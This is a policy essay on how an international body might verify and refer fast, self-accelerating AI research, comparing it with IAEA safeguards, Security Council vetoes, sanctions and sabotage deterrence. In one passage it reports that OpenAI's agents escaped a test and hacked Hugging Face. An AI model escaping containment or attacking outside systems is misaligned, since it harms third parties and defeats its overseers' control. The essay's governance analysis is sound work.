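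A holder could also borrow the rule in paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement and report that it could not verify that a developer's research was below the limit. Developers would then gain much less by withholding data. But AI measurements are currently so imprecise that the rule might cover every leading developer, so it would need a further condition, such as a failure to answer questions.

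The physical evidence in AI comes from chips and electricity. IFP describes devices that would record a data centre's power use to infer what kind of work its chips were doing, and spot checks that would rerun a small sample of computations to see whether they matched the declared work. Another idea is to let a trusted AI system inspect confidential files, answer a narrow question and then erase its memory. None of these methods is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

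Measuring a company's power use and rerunning its computations could expose a false statement about how it used its chips, but would not show that an ordinary-looking experiment had produced a much better algorithm. Detecting that would still depend on the company's research records and on employees willing to explain them.

### From the company to the host state

A nuclear safeguards agreement makes the state responsible for everyone who handles nuclear material under its control. The IAEA held South Korea responsible even for experiments that its government said it had not known about. An AI agreement could work the same way if each host state promised to obtain data from its developers, pass it to the holder and correct any problem the holder found. Without that promise, the holder could show that a company had done something alarming, but not that the host state had broken an agreement.

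American law does not yet provide the first step. California and New York require leading AI companies to publish their safety frameworks, but IFP finds that neither state requires disclosures specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to reveal that its agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face.

Two bills in Congress would go further. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report on any internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate AI research. The US government would then learn of such a model early, but as IFP describes the bills, neither provides for passing the warning abroad.

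A holder could follow the IAEA's example by questioning the company first, then approaching the host state, and telling other governments only if it got no satisfactory answer. In the United States, the natural contact would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. These quiet early steps carry a risk in AI that they seldom carry in nuclear cases. A state suspected of a nuclear breach usually knows what it has been doing, but a host state might learn from the holder that one of its companies had a decisive lead, and could then protect the project or take it over.

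It may also be unclear which state to approach. The White House says that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on American Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. China has authority over the company, Thailand over the data centre, and the United States over exports of the chips. An agreement would have to specify which of them must answer the holder's questions, or require each to answer questions about the part it controls.

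The evidence would be dangerous to share. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A count of missing plutonium gives a rival little help in building a bomb, but an explanation of why one company's research has sped up may show its competitors how to do the same. If those competitors' governments sat on the board of the body holding the evidence, using it to prove a case could help the competitors speed up their own research.

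METR's terms partly solve this problem. They let METR share its broadest conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and tell readers whether a finding depended significantly on hidden evidence. That may be enough for a public warning, but governments would probably want more before voting for sanctions, particularly after the forged documents about Iraq and uranium from Niger.

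### What existing proposals would do

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. Any unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove the developer's intent.

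The treaty would also ban research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, because a limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. IFP thinks the factor may be at least 10. After three years, a training run of the permitted size could produce a model that now takes 27 times as much computation on the lower estimate, or 1,000 times as much on the higher one. The IAEA's 8-kilogram yardstick for plutonium does not weaken in a comparable way.

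An Executive Council of the United States and China would run the treaty and decide by consensus. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could order an inspection at short notice. If it found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes.

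Consensus would let the United States and China each block a finding against itself, as permanent members can in the Security Council. The draft gets round this by letting any party with credible evidence take Protective Actions alone, which the draft's own council then reviews. Except in emergencies, the party should first try other steps, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. Those strikes damaged enrichment plants, but inspectors also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre could likewise leave a holder unable to see what a project is doing.

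The treaty also has a timing problem. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. They concede that if such a system already existed, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new systems, which would require more invasive measures. METR's findings suggest that governments may already need some of those measures.

Another proposal calls for a convention at the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress. A panel of leading experts, guided by technical tests, investment and economic data, would declare that the explosion had begun. The United States would have promised in advance to pause the most advanced AI development for one month and host talks on new treaties. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates. The plan has no penalties and relies on countries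 wanting to take part in the talks.

A panel could weigh conflicting evidence, so the outcome would not depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2. But the panel could also make a false declaration because AI had passed a set of tests while progress was otherwise ordinary. The plan assumes that the United States leads by more than a month, which is consistent with IFP's estimate of a lead of about eight months over China. The plan's largest weakness is that only the American government could enforce the American pause.

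AI company employees have asked for something more limited. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It urged the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. It said that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

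OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack a week earlier. Sam Altman said the breach had made the company pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This may have made executives more willing to support the idea, but the letter committed nobody to slowing down. It called for a capacity to act without specifying what would trigger its use or who would decide.

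IFP has proposed those details for the United States. Under its plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would work with companies and outside experts to set thresholds for severe risk from automated research. If a company crossed one, officials would consider encouraging it to move chips and staff to safety research, applications or paying customers. The plan relies on incentives, and IFP does not think current evidence justifies putting it into effect. IFP also wants the US government to use its AI talks with China to develop common guidelines and discuss verification methods.

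Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are usually vaguer. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that projects above a threshold of capability or computing power should answer to an international authority, which would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They did not set the threshold or describe what would happen after a failed inspection. In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked the Security Council for evaluation and verification systems, but he did not specify an enforcement step either.

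### Objections to the nuclear model

The most common objection is that inspectors can count uranium but not software, which anyone can copy. Supporters answer that inspectors could count chips, because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. This is a good answer for today's largest projects, but it becomes weaker each year as algorithms improve, so Scher and colleagues also propose banning research.

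Nuclear inspectors can also use a physical measure, how far a country has enriched its uranium, as a rough guide to danger. AI research has no similar measure, because the same chips and methods can speed up work on medicines, cyberattacks or the next AI model. A strict limit could therefore block much useful work. IFP worries that governments might adopt blunt measures, such as a ban on new data centres, if they wait for a crisis before acting.

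Scher and colleagues criticise the nuclear model as too lenient. They credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and built weapons, and North Korea left. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues believe it might not survive a single superintelligence, so they would accept much more intrusive inspections and the use of force. Readers who think superintelligence is unlikely or controllable have far less reason to accept these measures.

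Getting the necessary countries to join may be harder than solving any of the technical problems. The IAEA could exempt the strongest powers from its full inspections, but an AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, the two countries most able to refuse. IFP points to a different Cold War precedent, the agreements that Washington and Moscow verified without trusting each other. Under a similar arrangement, a warning about an American developer would go first to Beijing, and vice versa.

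## Would referral work for self-accelerating AI research?

Suppose the United States and China get past these obstacles and set up a holder. Every leading developer sends it confidential figures each quarter. Governments sit on its board, as at the IAEA, and the board can report a danger to the Security Council even if nobody has broken a rule. Then one American company's figures show that its last three models took 12, 8 and 5 months to build, although it added hardly any researchers or chips. The company answers the holder's questions, but its answers don't explain the speedup. Officials in Washington say the company's research is its own business.

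This invented case favors the holder because the pattern is clearer than anything METR found at Anthropic, although three intervals are still weak evidence. Making the company Chinese would change little, since China and the United States both have a veto on the Security Council.

Anyone who wants the board to refer this case has to defend five premises:

1. Governments would believe the finding even though the holder did not publish the data.
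2. The Security Council, or some substitute, could act on it.
3. That action would restrain the developer.
4. It would come in time.
5. It would not make matters worse.

A referral would achieve little beyond publicity if governments did not believe it, could not act on it or acted too late. It could do more harm than making no referral if it provoked a rival.

### Belief without the data

People sometimes accept a finding when they cannot see the evidence. Anthropic had redacted much of METR's study, but AP (2026) reported on the day the study came out that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Cotra called the study the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years.

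Research on nuclear intelligence also supports the premise. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that governments often want to expose another country's violation but keep quiet to protect their sources. An international organisation can help if it can analyse and act on the intelligence without passing it around. Carnegie and Carson used data on past disclosures and every known case of nuclear proliferation, and found that governments shared more once the IAEA could better protect their secrets, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, agrees that sharing is risky for both spy agencies and inspectors, but considers it critical to verifying arms control.

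In those nuclear cases, however, secrecy protected the accuser's sources, whereas a holder's secrecy would protect the accused company. The company could deny the finding and forbid the holder to publish the figures that might settle the matter. Its government, not having seen the figures, could defend the company in good faith.

METR's study did not face this problem, because Anthropic had given METR access and had said it might soon cross the threshold. Some readers were also easy to convince. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) reports only minor changes to his expectations because he already thought that research was speeding up. Even so, he wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full evidence. A government deciding whether to punish an ally's leading company would surely want to see the full evidence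 too.

Publishing everything might not end the argument either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 than 2, or closer to 3. Governments would still be arguing over whether the speedup was modest or historic.

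Someone might also leak part of the data, and the holder would have to watch others argue from that fragment. In 2012 officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme leaked a document to the Associated Press to support their case for stopping it. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, describes speculation in Vienna that the leakers were Israeli or Western officials who wanted to prevent a negotiated settlement. The IAEA's Director General refused to say whether the agency knew of the document.

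Two rules could reduce these problems. First, a company that publicly disputed a finding would give up confidentiality for the figures it disputed. Second, a few experts, including one chosen by the host state and one by its main rival, could read the full data in a secure room and report only whether it supported the finding. If the American and Chinese experts both said it did, the US government would find the warning hard to dismiss. With rules like these, the premise is plausible for a warning but remains doubtful for sanctions, because governments would have to justify them to companies and voters who had not seen the data.

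### Acting without the host state's vote

None of the states that the IAEA Board reported to the Security Council had a veto there, although some had an ally that did. If a company were reported for self-accelerating AI research, its own government would vote on whether the Council should act against the company.

The Council could at least discuss the warning if nine members wanted to, since no veto can block a meeting.

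The UN Charter also limits the veto for some decisions. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, but not from votes under Chapter VII, which allows sanctions. If the United States abstained from Chapter VI votes, the Council could investigate the project or recommend talks, but Washington could still veto sanctions. It could also deny that a fast research project is a dispute, or that the United States is a party to one. Council members have seldom enforced the rule. In February 2022, for instance, Russia vetoed a draft resolution about its own invasion of Ukraine.

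A permanent member may also abstain, as China did on North Korea in 1993. The United States might abstain if it wanted the company restrained but preferred others to take the blame. However, it could restrain the company much more quickly under its own laws.

No country has a veto in the General Assembly. The Assembly's debates on Council vetoes, like the one on Iran in October 2026, cannot overturn them, but a 1950 resolution called Uniting for Peace lets it do more than debate. If a veto stops the Council from dealing with a threat to peace, nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session of the Assembly within 24 hours. The Assembly may then recommend that all countries take joint measures, including sanctions. It used this procedure in March 2022, when 141 countries voted to demand that Russia leave Ukraine. Russia did not leave, because the Assembly's recommendations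 are not binding.

A group of willing states would have more practical power, because AI depends on an international supply chain. Much of the equipment for making advanced chips comes from the Netherlands and Japan, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. These governments could cut off the company's new supplies without a UN vote. But all three rely on the United States for their defence, which makes them unlikely to try. An embargo would also leave the company with the chips it already had, and in this case it had sped up its research without adding many.

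Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about coalitions. They expect that one led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other country, using economic sanctions on the reluctant ones if necessary. Such a coalition could deal with a developer in a third country, but it could form only if both leading host states already wanted to stop, so it cannot replace the consent that is missing here.

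So the premise is only half true. Many bodies could condemn the project or ask the company to slow down, but none could require it to unless the US government agreed.

### Pressure on the company

The nuclear record is a biased sample for judging whether sanctions would work if some group of countries did impose them. Taken at face value, it suggests that they would fail, since North Korea built a bomb under sanctions and Iran kept enriching uranium.

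In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions against nuclear programmes credible. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that sanctions since then have not halted programmes already under way, but the threat has deterred other countries from starting one. Leaders consider the risk before they begin. Those who depend heavily on the United States for trade or protection decide against it, and only isolated governments go ahead.

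Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb, and the threat of sanctions deters seven of them. The other three are isolated enough to carry on. The United States imposes sanctions on all three, and none stops. Anyone who counts only the sanctions imposed will find a success rate of zero, even though the threat prevented seven of the ten programmes.

Miller supports the argument with statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset on American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Reviewing his later book for ISSF, an international security forum, Julia MacDonald found his emphasis on American sanctions "convincing and supported by a significant body of evidence". Miller (2017) adds in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that countries with nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek weapons. Nuclear power attracts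 monitoring and gives a country more to lose from sanctions.

The same bias affects the record of referrals. The IAEA tries to settle problems quietly, so the Board mostly sees the cases where this fails. Comparing Iran after its referral with South Korea, which the Board never referred, would make referral look harmful even if it helped. The record of a body that referred AI companies would probably look just as bad, because companies willing to slow down would do so before its board voted.

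Miller's findings are mostly discouraging for this case. The company has already started, and sanctions have a poor record against programmes under way. Miller measures vulnerability by dependence on the United States, whose sanctions deterred other countries, but here the company is based in the United States. A credible penalty might still deter companies that have not yet automated much of their research, but it would have to exist before they began. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate all of their research by 2028.

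However, a company is easier to hurt than North Korea because it needs foreign customers, investors and staff who can resign. A public finding might worry these groups even without sanctions. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter in favour of being able to slow down. But some investors would read a finding as proof that the company was winning, and the US government could protect the company from a foreign boycott by buying more from it.

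The sanctioning countries' demands would matter a good deal. An order to stop all research would threaten the company's survival. The company could more easily accept IFP's idea of moving chips and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work or serving paying customers. Miller (2019) recommends that sanctions relief be prompt and meaningful, and that governments not withhold it over unrelated quarrels. In this case, governments could promise to lift restrictions as soon as inspectors confirmed that the company had moved the chips.

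Even then, the company could not undo its progress as Iran could by sending enriched uranium abroad, because researchers would still know any better methods they had found for training AI. Pressure could at most affect what the company did next, and only if it came early.

### The timetable

METR's measurements give a rough sense of how early. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) named the length of task that models can complete the time horizon. Kinniment and colleagues report that it has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>t/3.6</sup> over *t* months. The table applies this formula to three delays in the nuclear cases. The last column uses a slower estimate that IFP cites, a doubling every 7 months.

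| Delay | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth in task length | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, from the discrepancy to the 1993 referral | about 9 | 2.5 | 5.7 times | 1.3 |
| Iran, from the 2025 finding to the 2026 referral | 15 | 4.2 | 18 times | 2.1 |
| Iran, from the 2002 disclosure to the 2006 referral | 42 | 11.7 | about 3,250 times | 6 |

If a model could do 10-hour tasks when inspectors first noticed a problem, its successors would be doing 57-hour tasks by the time of a referral as quick as North Korea's. After a delay as long as Iran's second, they would be doing 180-hour tasks, which is more than four working weeks.

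The calculation compares the two timescales, but it does not predict what AI will be able to do. In the bottom row, a 10-hour task would grow to 32,500 hours, roughly 16 years of full-time work, and nobody could test a model on such tasks by timing people. The measure also covers mostly software tasks. A model that can handle tasks twice as long is not twice as dangerous or twice as fast at research. As Newsroom America explains, developers can train models by trial and reward most easily where a computer can check the answer. They have more trouble where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new line of research.

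In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that the trend exaggerates what models achieve in ordinary work. He compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on internal use, at a success rate of 80 per cent. The estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If he is right about the growth as well as the level, fewer doublings would occur over a nuclear timetable than the table suggests.

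The doubling time does not depend much on how METR handles its human data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, so Iran's 15 months would span between 3.8 and 4.6 doublings. The horizons were less certain. One type of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is about four months of progress at METR's rate.

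A steady doubling also leaves out the acceleration that worries the holder. In the invented case, the last model took five-eighths as long as the one before. If every later model did the same, the next would take a little over three months, the one after that just under two, and infinitely many models would arrive within eight and a third months. That is impossible, so the pattern has to break, perhaps because experiments still take time or chips run short, but the holder would not know when. Cotra makes a similar point about Anthropic, where a naive extrapolation of compounding progress implies superintelligence within a year.

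Supporters of referral can fairly reply that much of the nuclear delay was deliberate. Governments held back Iran's first referral for years to get concessions, and they did not have to wait 15 months over the second. When the Board was determined to act, it referred North Korea 51 days after Hans Blix formally asked for a special inspection.

But even the quickest precedents add up to about four and a half months: 11 weeks for METR to study one cooperating company, the 51 days for North Korea, and another week before the Council issued its bland statement. That is 1.2 doublings, and the company would probably have finished its next model. A statement also doesn't restrain anyone, and sanctions take longer. The Board referred Iran in February 2006, and the first sanctions came in December, nearly three doublings later at today's rate.

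The Council can act much faster when it wants to, as when it adopted sanctions within five days of North Korea's first nuclear test. Governments could prepare to act as quickly on AI by agreeing in advance on what evidence would count and what the company would have to do. Without such preparation, action would probably come too late for a company whose models arrive every few months. If capabilities jumped every week or day, as in the worst scenarios IFP considers, no committee of governments could keep up.

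### How a warning could backfire

The company might stop sending data. Iran withdrew its voluntary cooperation within two days of the 2006 referral, and nuclear powers have also stopped cooperating with each other. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States formally accused Russia in January 2023 of breaking New START, their treaty limiting nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation the next month. It had already halted inspections, and it blamed the suspension on Western support for Ukraine, so the accusation was at most part of the cause. Both countries said they would still keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could inspect the other to check.

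A law requiring companies to send data would help, because a company that stopped sending it would be committing an offence. But the US government would have to enforce the law against a company it was defending at the UN. Other developers watching the case might also start to record less about how their research was going.

The effect on rivals is a bigger danger. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, study when exposing a violation weakens the rule it was meant to protect. In their account, a government that learns how many others cheat may expect less disgrace if it cheats too, and one that learns of a neighbour's secret weapons programme may start its own in self-defence.

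Their model has an enforcer, a possible violator and another state that cannot see what the violator does. The enforcer knows about the violation and must decide whether to reveal it. It gains from each state that obeys the rule, say 1 per state, and loses a little, say 0.1, if it hides the evidence. If exposure would make the violator stop, both states obey and the enforcer gets 2. If the violator would carry on and the other state would copy it, the enforcer gets 0 by revealing the violation and 0.9 by hiding it, because the other state still obeys. The enforcer should therefore hide a violation when exposure would not stop it and would lead others to break the rule when they otherwise wouldn't. In all other cases it should reveal the violation.

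Carnegie and Carson tested this on declassified American documents about other countries' nuclear programmes. They found that US leaders concealed programmes they thought irreversible and likely to spread, and shared information about the others to reassure governments and organise punishment. This is evidence about American motives, but it does not prove that each secret prevented another country from seeking a bomb.

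The hypothetical AI case fits the conditions for keeping quiet. Sanctions are unlikely to stop the company, and China has a strong reason to respond. China could move more chips to automated research the same week without breaking any rule, since no limit on the speed of research exists. Its developers would also learn that someone had sped up research without many more chips, and therefore that a better method exists.

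Silence also has a drawback, because governments that suspect a monitor of hiding violations will not be reassured when it reports nothing. Carnegie and Carson suggest that a monitor with less freedom to choose what it reveals, such as an international organisation, may ease this problem in some conditions. A holder might publish a brief assessment of every developer each quarter, in the same format, so that no single announcement came as a shock. But these assessments would also show which developers were ahead.

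Rivals may find out anyway. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without the other country's help, and China has every reason to do the same. The holder would then be correcting an estimate Beijing already had. An accurate finding might even calm a government whose spies had overestimated the company's lead.

A frightened rival could also attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a country close to dominating AI should expect sabotage. They call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and, in the extreme case, bomb data centres. The three expect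 the threat to discourage any country from racing for sole control of superintelligence. To keep the deterrent stable, they want governments to make the steps of escalation clear and build data centres away from cities.

A holder's finding could support this kind of deterrence by giving both sides the same facts and reducing the risk of an attack over a false alarm. It could equally trigger an attack. Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear strike, whereas METR could not tell reliably whether Anthropic's research had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A government that believed it had only weeks left might not wait for better data. It also could not be sure that sabotage would work, because the company could keep copies of its methods elsewhere and start again with less outside scrutiny.

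The 2025 bombing of Iran shows that the danger of an attack is real, even though the IAEA's finding probably did not cause the bombing. The United States could retaliate on a scale that Iran could not, so China would have far more reason to hesitate before attacking. But if China believed that an American company was about to gain a permanent advantage, it would also see more to lose by holding back. A public finding that nobody can enforce looks more likely to speed up the race than to start a war, but either would defeat its purpose.

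### Three courses in this case

The holder could refer the company at once, threaten a referral to get concessions, or warn Washington in confidence.

| Course | Who learns first | What it might gain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate referral | All governments on the board, then the Security Council | A public warning before the next model arrives | A veto, a faster race and an end to the data |
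| Referral held back as leverage | All governments on the board | Access to research records, or a temporary slowdown | The company makes small concessions and keeps working |
| Confidential warning | The host state | Quick action under American law | Washington protects the project or takes it over |

Immediate referral would treat every government alike, and nobody could accuse the holder of a cover-up. But it depends on all five premises, and the weakest are those about acting without the host state and acting in time. It would alert China on the first day, and the United States could veto any binding response.

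The threat of referral worked on Iran for a while because Iran feared the Security Council. The United States does not, so whoever held the threat would have to aim it at the company, which might hand over some records to avoid a public scandal. Iran also learned to make concessions just before IAEA Board meetings. A company could do the same every quarter, and the delay would suit a fast-moving AI project even more than delay suited diplomats in 2003.

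An Iranian bomb would mainly have endangered other countries, but an AI project that escaped its developers' control could harm the United States first. Washington therefore has its own reason to act on a confidential warning, and it has the police, courts and export controls to intervene. Past arms control also gives some reason to think private warnings can work. Under the START I nuclear arms treaty, American and Russian officials discussed suspected violations in a private commission that either side could call into special session. Wasil and colleagues report that the two countries resolved their disputes under the treaty.

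American officials might instead see the company's speed as a lead worth protecting. IFP cautions that a company could keep for itself models far more powerful than any it sells, and a secret warning would let the government share that advantage. Pausing would also appear to put the lead at risk, since Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The warning is more likely to work if China has already promised to slow its own developers in the same circumstances.

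For this company, the best choice is a confidential warning with a short, fixed deadline. The holder might give Washington 30 days to show that the company had moved chips away from automated research, or to let independent experts see why its models were arriving faster. If Washington did neither, the holder would tell every government on its board at the same time and ask for a Security Council meeting, which no veto could prevent. At METR's rate, the length of task that models can manage would grow by about a fifth in those 30 days.

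Findlay argues against making the nuclear process automatic, because none of its cases moved directly through the steps in the IAEA's Statute and officials needed room to improvise. His argument is also relevant to AI research, because the holder might be wrong about the data. The holder could let the experts decide what the figures mean and still refuse to extend the deadline.

The one clear exception to the plan is a project that the US government is already running. A private warning would then only give the government a month's notice, so the holder should tell all the governments at once.
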